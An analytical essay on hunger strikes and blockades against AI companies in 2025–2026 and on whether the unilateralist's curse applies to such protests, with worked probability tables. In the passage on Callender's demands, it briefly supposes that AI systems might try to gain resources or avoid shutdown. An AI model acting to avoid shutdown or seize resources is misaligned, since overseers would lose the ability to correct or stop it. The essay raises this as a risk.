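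The main criticism of the demand is that it requires so little of DeepMind. Mikhail Samin, who counts himself part of the same movement, argued with Trazzi on the forum LessWrong during the strikes. He thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other companies would agree to stop unless the American government told them to, so Hassabis's promise would never take effect and would only make DeepMind's view public. Samin asked why Trazzi did not press the companies to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another forum member was sceptical of hunger strikes but called Trazzi's demand "a very smart move" because DeepMind could accept it without giving anything up and campaigners would gain a publicity victory. Samin repeated that in practice the companies would not all stop.

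If Trazzi had got his promise from three companies, each would have promised to halt if the other two halted. All three could then stop without breaking their word, but they could also all carry on, because nobody's condition would have been met. To start a pause, somebody would still have to set a date, decide which companies and models count, and check that the others had really stopped. Trazzi's wording makes this slightly less of a problem, since his condition was that the other companies *agree* to halt, and a matching promise might count as agreement.

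Samin is right that the promise would not have slowed anything in September 2025, but it would still have some value. Companies often justify carrying on by saying that their rivals would not stop. If three companies made the promise, none of them could honestly say that, and they would have to argue about dates and inspections instead. That would be a modest gain for campaigners who want a treaty, but only if several companies make the promise.

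### Fear of blame

A hunger strike might influence a company by making it fear blame for the striker's suffering, by convincing people that the striker is sincere, or by drawing other people into the protest.

A hunger strike can coerce a company through blame. A company that thinks only of its own interests should give in when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the striker comes to serious harm, *B* is the damage to the company's reputation if that happens, and *C* is what it would lose by giving in. Many of the best-known hunger strikers, such as the British suffragettes and the ten Irish republicans who died in 1981, were prisoners, so the public could readily blame the state for what happened to them. A company has no such responsibility for a man who sits on the pavement outside and can go home whenever he likes, which makes *B* smaller.

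Samin objected that these strikes lacked nearly everything needed for coercion. In his view, a hunger strike can be very powerful when the demand is just, the target must either give in or look like a villain, the strategy is wise, and a group supports the striker. He did not think AI companies would realistically change course for a small number of outsiders. Trazzi answered that the objection applied mostly to Reichstadter. He said his own request was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and that he had never portrayed Hassabis as a villain.

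Samin replied that a hunger strike is the wrong tool for someone who doesn't want the target to look like a villain for refusing. Another member asked whether any protest could avoid this, since the charge against the companies is that they may cause human extinction. Samin's side answered that a march can oppose one decision without implying much about the people who made it, whereas a hunger strike makes them look cruel for letting someone suffer. That seems right about how hunger strikes affect an audience. Trazzi wanted the moral seriousness of a hunger strike without making its target look like a villain, and it is doubtful that this was possible.

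A planned end to the fast weakens the threat further. One forum member told Trazzi in person before the strike that the logic did not work. The member argued that if Trazzi was not willing to die, DeepMind should ignore him, and that if he did die, the world would lose someone who could have helped and DeepMind should still ignore him. Sheremet had said he would fast for one to three weeks, which the same member called "unambiguously not a threat" to starve to death. In the comparison above, *p* is then close to zero, so the company can disregard even a very large *B*.

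Trazzi could still hope to succeed by making *C* very small, and the conditional pause did that about as well as any demand could. Hassabis did not make the promise during the strike. One possible reason is that giving in to even a small demand could encourage more hunger strikes by showing that they work.

Reichstadter's protest was the better test of whether a hunger strike could coerce a company. He set no end date, the risk to him rose every day, and he had said he would end the strike if he got a meeting. Amodei never met with him, and Reichstadter gave up after 30 days. It was better that he stopped, but the company would have learned that it could wait out a hunger strike.

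### Proof of sincerity

A hunger strike is what economists call a costly signal. People discount warnings that are easy to give, but someone who goes hungry for a month over a danger almost certainly believes in it. That gives observers who suspected that talk of extinction was a pose or a marketing trick some reason to reconsider.

A hunger strike can show that activists are sincere, but most people who doubt the danger don't think the activists are lying. They want to know whether AI could really kill everyone, and a sincere person can be wrong about that. Samin made this point when he wrote that the public needs to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. People who hear that a man is refusing food learn only that someone is very frightened. Samin worried that the strikers would get the sort of attention given to "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots".

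Reichstadter's hunger strike is even weaker evidence of AI's dangers because he had already fasted over climate change, so his willingness to fast is better evidence about him than about AI. Trazzi's is slightly more informative, since he had worked as a researcher on the problem he was warning about. Even so, a researcher's reasons are more persuasive than his hunger strike, and he can publish them without fasting.

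Some forum members defended the strikes on simpler grounds. One thought that respectable people had to be able to discuss the risk of extinction, and that a hunger strike could plausibly help with that. Another suggested judging publicity roughly by whether it brings attention, whether the attention is mostly friendly, and whether anyone has lied or broken the law. The strikes did reasonably well by that standard, and unlike the blockades they were legal. A third member accepted that the strikes had brought publicity but disliked that they made AI activism as a whole look more like Stop AI. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if an interview with a good message went viral in the United States.

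Samin had also talked to Reichstadter before the strike and come away thinking that Reichstadter was doing it mainly because it felt like the proper thing to do, which Samin called "vibe-protesting". Reichstadter's announcement partly supports this view. "We are in an emergency," it ended. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." Some people will find that a good reason to act whether or not the strike works, but it doesn't explain how the strike was supposed to change Anthropic.

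Trazzi did offer an account, a few hours before he began his own strike. He explained why Anthropic might be a better place to protest than OpenAI, even though Anthropic had the better reputation for safety:

- Many of its employees cared about safety, so a man starving at the entrance would start arguments inside the company. Trazzi believed that such employees had been one of the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, the year before. The other was its investor Amazon.
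- Amodei had warned about AI in public more than other chief executives, and would look inconsistent if he acted against the striker.
- Anthropic's leaders were likelier than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting.
- Stop AI had a history at OpenAI, which would probably have removed the striker sooner.

Samin thought these reasons were obvious and superficial, but they are at least testable. The meeting never happened, and the prediction about arguments among the staff is harder to check from outside.

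### Recruiting other strikers

The best evidence that the strikes had an effect is that they seem to have drawn in other protesters. Trazzi wrote that he did not think he would have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and Sheremet then joined Trazzi. The forum member who had warned Trazzi in person summed up Trazzi's theory as "If I do this, other people might", and admitted that it seemed to be true. Outside Anthropic, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin her own fast. She had met Reichstadter about three months earlier at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies, and her worries included lost jobs, data privacy and the energy that data centres use.

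Recruiting more strikers does not solve the problem with coercion. If the new strikers are also unwilling to die, the company can ignore several people as easily as one. If they are willing, the person who inspired them has drawn them into more danger than he accepted himself. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum reported the post announcing Reichstadter's strike to the moderators, arguing that attention from a small, sympathetic group would encourage others to harm themselves. What happened to Trazzi lends support to that concern.

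Reichstadter and Trazzi may have done more good by recruiting people to easier forms of protest. Trazzi went on to found Stop the AI Race, and Reichstadter joined its march in March 2026. Some marchers may have heard of the cause through the strikes. But people who would never consider fasting can still join a march, and the London and San Francisco groups had organised marches before September 2025, so it is hard to say how many came because of the strikes.

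### What the companies and their staff did

Anthropic made no public response to the 2025 strike. Morgan writes that DeepMind did not respond either, but DeepMind gave a statement to The Verge, a technology news site. Hassabis did not make the promise that Trazzi wanted.

The strikers got a better response from individual employees. Trazzi wrote from outside the office that people from Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to support him. He also reported conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, who led the company's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A forum member who passed this on described Silver as "vaguely sympathetic" and said this was already a better result than they had expected. In a 22-minute documentary released some months later, Trazzi presented the employees' support as one of the strike's results. He offered the film as his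 answer to Samin, with whom he had agreed to look back at the end of the year.

Samin doubted that these conversations had changed anyone's mind. He said some people at DeepMind already thought extinction more likely than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is famous for thinking it very likely. He expected them to sympathise with a hunger striker outside and then go back to work. At most, he thought, they might mention the strike to colleagues as a way to bring up the reasons for it.

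Reichstadter had also put his hopes in Anthropic's staff. On the video call with Sheremet, he retold the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. More than a year later, David Krueger of Evitable questioned how much the demonstrations of November 2026 would influence employees, some of whom he said had "really drunk the Kool-Aid", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*.

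In July 2026, staff from several AI companies signed a joint letter asking Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing AI development. They singled out the danger of AI systems that design their own successors, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". Their request was much closer to the appeal to government that Samin had recommended than to either striker's demand.

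### Did Hassabis make the promise later?

Hassabis later came close to what Trazzi had asked of him. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, four months after Trazzi's strike, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a passage from Robert Wright's newsletter that includes this reply.

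Hassabis was asked nearly the question that Trazzi had wanted him to answer, but his answer fell short of what Trazzi asked for. He said he thought he would advocate for a pause, but did not say that DeepMind would stop. He was responding to a journalist's hypothetical question, so people could not hold the company to his answer as they could to a published commitment. He also said that a pause would need "international collaboration", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, which adds governments to Trazzi's condition about companies.

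Hassabis didn't credit the strike. He said that he was already "on record" about what he would like to see, and that he had always dreamed of the companies collaborating scientifically as human-level AI came near. He refused to sign the open letter of March 2023 and has since explained that a halt by the signatories alone was no use because "you need the whole world to pause, including China". If that was his reason at the time, he already held most of the conditional view two years before the strike. Trazzi's demand also doesn't address Hassabis's concern that chips and data centres would keep improving during a long pause, so that when it ended a lone programmer at home might have the computing power of a whole data centre.

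Amodei, who was also at Davos, was less forthcoming. He said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down". Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026) reports that on a panel with Hassabis, who wanted a slightly slower pace, Amodei conceded only that he preferred Hassabis's longer forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. During the LessWrong exchange, someone had suggested that if one chief executive answered the strikers, those who stayed silent would look villainous, and Samin had offered to bet against it. At Davos, Hassabis more or less accepted a universal pause while Amodei focused on its difficulties, and there was no obvious outcry against Amodei.

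Transformer describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer a slowdown but none will slow down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, each company would want to keep going even if it knew the others had stopped, because it could then win outright. A promise to stop if the others did would be worthless without inspectors, since every company would be tempted to cheat. If the companies would rather stop once they were sure of the others, the problem is easier, mostly one of trust, and public promises could help. Hassabis's answer suggests the easier problem, while Amodei's remark about enforcement suggests that he fears the harder one, at least with China.

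By July 2026 Hassabis had gone further. He proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading labs could coordinate a "slowdown". Semafor connects his proposal to "Plan A", a scheme by influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. Hassabis's proposal is narrower than Trazzi's, since the labs would slow down only after the body had found a serious danger.

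EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow down. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. It did not promise to halt if the others halted, so Trazzi's request remained unmet, as did Reichstadter's first demand. Of the strikers' demands, the essay comes closest to meeting Reichstadter's call for Anthropic to use its influence to end the race.

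The timing makes it hard to credit the hunger strike with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Reichstadter fasted outside Amodei's office in September 2025, and Amodei's essay came out in September 2026. Several events were much closer to the essay: the Hugging Face break-in, the staff letter and Hassabis's proposal all came in July, and Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic. EconoTimes also raised the possibility of a commercial motive, asking in its headline whether the call was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat".

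Comparing the companies that had hunger strikers with those that did not gives a rough check on the strikes' influence. Nobody fasted outside OpenAI or xAI in 2025, yet Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both backed Amodei's call before Hassabis did. Hassabis then said that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If the heads of all four companies reached roughly the same position, hunger strikes at two of them probably were not the cause. The comparison is crude, because the executives watch one another and OpenAI had blockades instead, but it is some evidence that the strikes did not make a large difference.

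No one at either company is known to have credited the hunger strikes with any influence. Futurism wrote in March 2026 that the strike outside Anthropic had "failed to pause development", which is true, though few people probably expected it to. Google DeepMind employees who spoke with Trazzi may have repeated his arguments in meetings, in which case his strike had some effect that outsiders can't see.

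### Elliot Callender's strike

Callender, 22, began his hunger strike on 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic's shares started trading. His main demand was that the company "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). According to Davis, Anthropic had disclosed in its share prospectus earlier that month that its technology had passed a threshold at which it would need precautions against RSI.

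He listed eight conditions and said that he would stop if any one of them were met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) sets them out:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product. The warning has to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid shutdown, say how long researchers have discussed extinction, and point to the Hugging Face break-in.
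- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses its executive powers to halt RSI at home.
- Callender decides that he could spend his time better on something else, such as finding ways to improve human cognition.
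- Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health deteriorates past limits that he has set.

Anthropic controls only the first two, and only the warning label is remotely likely. Like the conditional pause, the label would have the company repeat, in a more awkward place, something it had half said already. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that AI could end humanity, and Callender wanted it to tell its customers. Unlike the conditional pause, the label would take effect immediately and would not depend on any other company. It would not slow the research, although a customer who read it might ask why Anthropic was doing the research at all.

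He has been more open than Trazzi about trying to coerce the company. "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days," Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying. But the last four conditions on his list let him stop for reasons unrelated to Anthropic, and the limit on his health, though sensible, shows the company that he does not intend to die. His remaining leverage is the embarrassment of having him there every day. That depends on reporters continuing to come, and a company that has just gone public at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion can withstand a good deal of embarrassment. He also said that if Anthropic did give in, he would take the same demand to OpenAI, which gives both companies a reason to refuse.

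Callender has also tried the approach Samin recommended to Trazzi, asking Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom's office and press for a special session of the legislature on RSI. This may be the more useful part of his protest, since a state law would bind both OpenAI and Anthropic instead of relying on their goodwill.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him on the second day, planning to fast for four days. On Thanksgiving, 26 November, several more people sat with Callender at a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, according to Pho. His fortieth day would fall on 1 January 2027.

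## The unilateralist's curse, step by step

Callender could stop eating and Reichstadter could chain OpenAI's door without anyone's permission. When many people share a cause and any of them can act alone, the person who thinks most highly of an idea decides whether it happens, and that person is the most likely to have overrated it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They show that harmful initiatives happen too often even when everyone means well and nobody is biased towards acting.

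Their opening example concerns scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery would help others prepare defences, but it might also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing it is too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

Economists had already found the same pattern in auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Bidders guess what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest guess wins. If the guesses are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner overpays.

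### How the chance of a mistake grows

In the model, *N* people all want the same thing. An initiative has a true value *V* for everyone, positive if it would do good and negative if it would do harm. Each person sees only an estimate of *V*, which is *V* plus an error, and the errors are independent of one another. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero, and the initiative happens if at least one person acts.

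Suppose that *V* is −1, so the initiative would do harm. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and +1. A person acts by mistake only if their error is greater than +1, which pushes their estimate above zero. That happens about 16% of the time, so one person alone holds back about 84% of the time.

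With five people, the initiative fails to happen only if all five hold back. The chance of that is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 42%, so the chance that somebody goes ahead is 58%. To write this for any number of people, let *F*(*x*) stand for the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. Mathematicians call *F* the cumulative distribution of the error. Each person holds back with probability *F*(−*V*), and the initiative happens with probability

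1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

The formula gives these chances that a harmful initiative goes ahead:

| People able to act | Harmful (*V* = −1) | Very harmful (*V* = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

These numbers and those below are illustrative. They depend on assumed values for *V* and for the spread of the errors, and nobody facing a real decision knows either. The pattern is more general. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that the chance of a mistake keeps rising towards certainty as *N* grows, unless the initiative is so bad that nobody could misjudge it by enough to think it worth doing.

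This result looks odd because large groups are often wise. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided each member is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. The average of the members' estimates also tends to get closer to the truth. But when anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows.

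### What caution costs

Each person could compensate by requiring a higher estimate before acting. With ten people, the chance that someone takes the harmful initiative returns to the one-person level of 16% if each acts only when their estimate is above about 1.1. A person would then need an error of more than 2.1 to take it, which happens to any one person less than 2% of the time.

The same bar also holds people back from good initiatives. If *V* is +1, a person who requires an estimate of at least 1.1 will act only about 45% of the time. This hardly matters when all ten are willing to act, because the chance that at least one clears the bar is still 99.8%. But if eight of them are too busy or afraid to act whatever they think, the initiative depends on the other two, and the higher bar cuts its chance of going ahead from 97% to about 70%.

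Those two people have set a bar for acting that suits a group of ten. If they had trusted their estimates, a harmful initiative with *V* at −1 would have gone ahead 29% of the time, compared with 82% for ten people. The right amount of caution depends on how many people would actually act if they liked the idea, and a person deciding alone often has to guess that number.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for acting when good and bad initiatives are equally common and large errors are about as common as large values of *V*. One person should act on any estimate above zero, two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1. Most of the increase in the threshold comes with the first few people.

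### When the assumptions fail

The 82% chance for ten people rests on four assumptions: they share a goal, their errors are independent, any one of them can bring the initiative about, and its effects fall on everyone.

Independence is probably the assumption that real groups break most often, because people who share a cause tend to read the same writers and trust the same experts. If all ten made exactly the same error, they would act or hold back together, and the chance of a harmful initiative would be 16% regardless of the group's size. Most groups fall between full independence and identical errors. If half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each person's error comes from a source that all ten share, the chance is about 54%, roughly the same as for four or five independent people.

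Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make its remedies less effective. If ten people with independent errors averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would carry out a harmful initiative less than 0.1% of the time. With half the error variance shared, they would do so about 9% of the time. Extra caution can also backfire. If ten people who all make the same error each adopt the bar of 1.1, they will carry out a good initiative 45% of the time, compared with 84% if they trusted their estimates.

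A reader made a similar point in the comments on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong. The reader imagined that 90% of a population belong to one religion and take their opinion on some topic from one guru. The guru's view seems to have majority support, but it is a single opinion that many people repeat. If the other 10% follow many different gurus and still agree that this one is wrong, their agreement may be better evidence. Someone who finds that nine colleagues oppose a plan should therefore ask how many of them reached that view independently.

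A bias that everyone shares differs from the curse. If people tend to be too optimistic, even someone deciding alone may go ahead with something harmful, and a vote will not correct the bias. If they tend to be too pessimistic, the curse can help by offsetting the pessimism, though Bostrom and colleagues think this may be rare.

When people do not share a goal, the model no longer shows that unilateral acts are too common. A person who acts when nobody else will may have the facts right and simply want something different. The others' refusal is then evidence of their aims. She may still be wrong to impose the effects on them, but averaging everyone's estimates cannot settle that, because they are estimating different things.

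The danger drops quickly if the initiative needs more than one person. With ten people and *V* at −1, the chance that at least two favour acting is 49%, and the chance that at least five do is about 1%. An initiative that needs a large following has therefore passed something like a vote by the time it goes ahead, although the followers may all be making the same mistake.

The curse also matters less when the harm from a mistake falls on the person who acts. Someone who starts a business on an over-optimistic forecast loses mostly their own money, and others benefit if it succeeds. The curse matters less, too, when mistakes are easy to undo, although undoing them takes effort and the harm may happen before anyone notices.

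The model also assumes that everyone who could act has considered it. Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England and released them in Australia in 1859. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many others could have imported rabbits, but it is unclear how many had judged it a bad idea and how many had never considered it. If most had never considered it, their inaction gave Austin no reason to think it was a bad idea.

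### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy, the principle of conformity, for people who are acting for the common good and could each start or block something alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to do so, by enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. The principle doesn't specify a method, but Bostrom and colleagues describe three: pooling judgments, adjusting one's own threshold, and deferring to a group or a rule.

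Pooling judgments means sharing evidence and arguments before anyone acts. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral concern, gives an example of ten groups that each judge a difficult decision correctly 90% of the time. The chance that none of them makes a harmful mistake is only about 35%. If checking one another's reasoning cut each group's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%. But people may not know who else is in a position to act, they may still disagree after talking, and pooling sometimes means revealing the secret they are trying to keep.

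A person who cannot consult anyone can still adjust their own threshold for acting. Their choice matters only if nobody else acts, so they should estimate the initiative's value assuming everyone else has decided against it. That value is usually lower than their first estimate. Sensible bidders at auctions similarly bid less than they think an item is worth.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum essay, works through this reasoning. A scientist who favours publishing assumes that the others have good grounds for silence, so she stays silent. But if the others reason in the same way, their silence is no evidence of what they think, and she should trust her own judgment. The essay's solution is for each scientist who favours publishing to do so only some of the time. For fifteen scientists who are each right 75% of the time, its formula gives a probability of about 15%.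 A harmful paper would then appear about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own judgment, and a useful paper would go unpublished about 18% of the time. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when the people involved are alike and cannot communicate, nobody can do better by departing alone from the best shared strategy.

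The essay concludes that only naive people are sure to fall under the curse as their numbers grow. Bostrom and colleagues largely accepted this, but they doubted that real people could do the calculation. The essay cites a study in which firms bidding in American federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But in eight experiments with about 1,500 people, including elected policymakers and doctors, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024, *It Only Takes One*) found that people act too readily when one decision can impose a risky event on everyone, although their reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome partly offsets this. Either way, the fifteen scientists would do far better to hold a vote, which would go wrong less than 2% of the time.

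People can defer to a group or a rule without changing their minds. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the group is no more likely to make a mistake than one person is. A vote is better, and people are more likely to accept it. If they can't hold one, each person can imagine how it would go and act only if they expect a majority in favour. People can also defer to laws and customs. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had discussed its dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

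For ten people with independent errors, the different rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful initiative (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (*V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 0 | 82% | almost always |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 1.1 | 16% | 99.8% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least six of the ten must be in favour | 0.2% | 99% |
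| The group acts on the average of its estimates | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The group still has to decide who gets a vote. Counting only those who could act is simple, but it leaves out people who considered the idea, rejected it and never acquired the means, as well as everyone else the initiative would affect. Bostrom and colleagues give arguments for a wider electorate, and for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result, but do not choose between them. The choice matters because three people might vote two to one for something that millions oppose.

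### When one person can block

The curse also works in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent. If *V* is +1 and any of ten people can veto the initiative, each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, and the chance that at least one of them blocks it is 82%. Bostrom and colleagues cite a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. The United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto most resolutions, is a modern example, although many vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes about the common good. A treaty to halt superintelligence would face the same problem if every signatory had to ratify it before it took effect.

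The principle of conformity therefore does not always favour inaction. Under it, a person with a veto should be slower to use it, and a committee that needs unanimity should consider a majority vote. Someone who invokes the curse against a proposal should check whether they are in the giantess's position.

### Does history favour conformity?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have done better if everyone had followed their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In the 2013 version they went further, calling it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The published paper leaves out Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the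 Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press. Most officials with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so an imagined vote among those officials would have stopped him.

The two versions offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the larger number who failed. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. In that case, removing only the curse could make things worse, which the 2013 version compares to wearing one new boot and one old moccasin. Finally, humanity may have made one long, unwise bet on science and got lucky. This last reply is the weakest, since it could explain away any historical record.

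In Ellsberg's case, Bostrom and colleagues suggest widening the imagined vote to include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted to see the papers. The principle could then allow his leak, but it would also be easier to abuse, because a person acting alone can usually think of some group that would approve.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history counts heavily against the principle. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. People already face strong pressure not to act alone, from the wish to fit in to the threat of prison, and the essay considers a general rule of conformity one more obstacle. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but says the dangers there are already well understood. It advises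 people who oppose an action to argue about the specific harm. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, adds that people's instinct to conform may already correct for the curse, in which case a deliberate principle would correct for it twice.

Some of these examples do not fit the model. Slaveholders and Nazis did not share Tubman's or Schindler's goals, so their disagreement gave Tubman and Schindler no reason to doubt themselves. One commenter made the same point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Semmelweis is a better example, because his fellow doctors also wanted their patients to live. But he could check his idea by counting deaths, and a hospital could easily have abandoned hand-washing if he was wrong. His case is therefore weaker evidence about actions that nobody can test in advance or undo. Another commenter thought technology had made such actions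 more common, and a third replied that people in every age could say the same.

The essay's advice to argue about specific harms is sound, but a person who knows they might be the outlier still has a reason to ask others why they have held back. Asking does not oblige them to give up the plan.

In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) takes a position between the two. He says the original argument "has the advantage of being true", but that societies often manage the curse without anyone thinking about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Countries that might alter the climate on their own would in practice have to negotiate with others, and the negotiations would pool their judgments.

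Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such safeguards. He lists small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI belongs to all three. His example of a poorly regulated area is lead in petrol, which no government of the 1920s was equipped to stop. He is most concerned about large technology companies, which can release a product to huge numbers of people before anyone can regulate it. He advises them not to rely on their own first judgment of whether a product will do good.

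## Does the objection fit blockades and hunger strikes?

Armstrong aimed his advice at technology companies, but people who worry about AI have mostly used the curse as an argument against one another. After the open letter of March 2023, and before Stop AI existed, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why nobody was taking direct action to pause AI development. The user listed options, mostly from the British climate movement, that ranged from pickets and slow marches to roadblocks, office occupations and sabotage. The user hoped these actions would create a crisis that companies and governments could not ignore, and lead to a moratorium.

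Another user replied that this might be a case of the unilateralist's curse. The first user thought this meant a responsible government pausing alone while worse ones carried on, but the second user was referring to the protesters. Suppose many members of LessWrong consider blockading OpenAI's offices and shouting that AI will kill everyone. Most decide against it, because it could make OpenAI's engineers hostile to safety work, polarise the debate, make people think of killer robots and make the whole field look crazy. A few think it would do good, so they go ahead, and the result affects everyone who shares the cause. The second user advised anyone considering such a protest to coordinate with a larger group, think more carefully and listen to other people's arguments.

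The critic assumed for the sake of the example that a majority was opposed. Nobody had counted votes, but it was a fair guess. The first user was surprised at how unpopular even a picket of OpenAI had been on LessWrong. In December 2026 Pho still found a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

### Oil companies and AI companies

The first user asked whether the objection would also count against blockading fossil-fuel companies. The critic thought it would be weaker there. Experts widely agree that more carbon dioxide in the air is bad, but they do not agree that AI will kill everyone. Oil companies have already faced so many protests that one more is unlikely to set the tone. And a clumsy climate policy usually still cuts emissions somewhat, but a clumsy AI policy might not make anyone safer.

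The first user answered that people can want a moratorium without expecting extinction, and cited a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. The user added that fear of a clumsy policy was a reason to ask for a competent one, and that there was almost no policy at the time. The survey is weak evidence of expert agreement, because people who choose to study AI risk mostly take it seriously already.

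Events have since weakened two of the critic's points. Many researchers at the leading AI companies have signed a warning about losing control of AI, and Anthropic has told its investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", as Formosa Deportiva reports. Activists have also held enough marches and sit-ins that the next one will not define the cause by itself. The objection was therefore stronger against the first blockade, in September 2024, than against the sit-in at Anthropic in November 2026.

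The point about clumsy policy has held up better. Climate campaigners often quarrel, but Transformer describes them as united by the goal of slowing and reversing heating, and almost any cut in emissions serves it. Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses and researchers who fear superintelligence share no such goal, and a rule that satisfies the writers may do nothing about extinction. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, written by climate activists, suggests that AI campaigners might also need to break the law if the threat came to look more likely. But the activists had learned "painstakingly" that one movement cannot copy another's methods, because culture, organisation and history all matter.

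### One small protest and a whole cause

A mistaken blockade can hurt campaigners who had no part in it, as coverage of the arrests at Anthropic's doors on 19 November 2026 shows. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) explained what the crowd wanted, but its headline was about the arrests and the photograph under it showed police holding Reichstadter. A reader who saw only those would have learned nothing about the former AI researchers who had spoken lawfully that morning. KTVU's report on the same day described the lawful rally first, so a sit-in does not always crowd out other coverage.

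Most of Stop AI's actions got far less coverage than that. A blockade that nobody hears about can neither damage the cause nor win anyone over. An activist therefore can't defend a blockade by claiming both that it will get attention and that it is too small to hurt anyone else's reputation.

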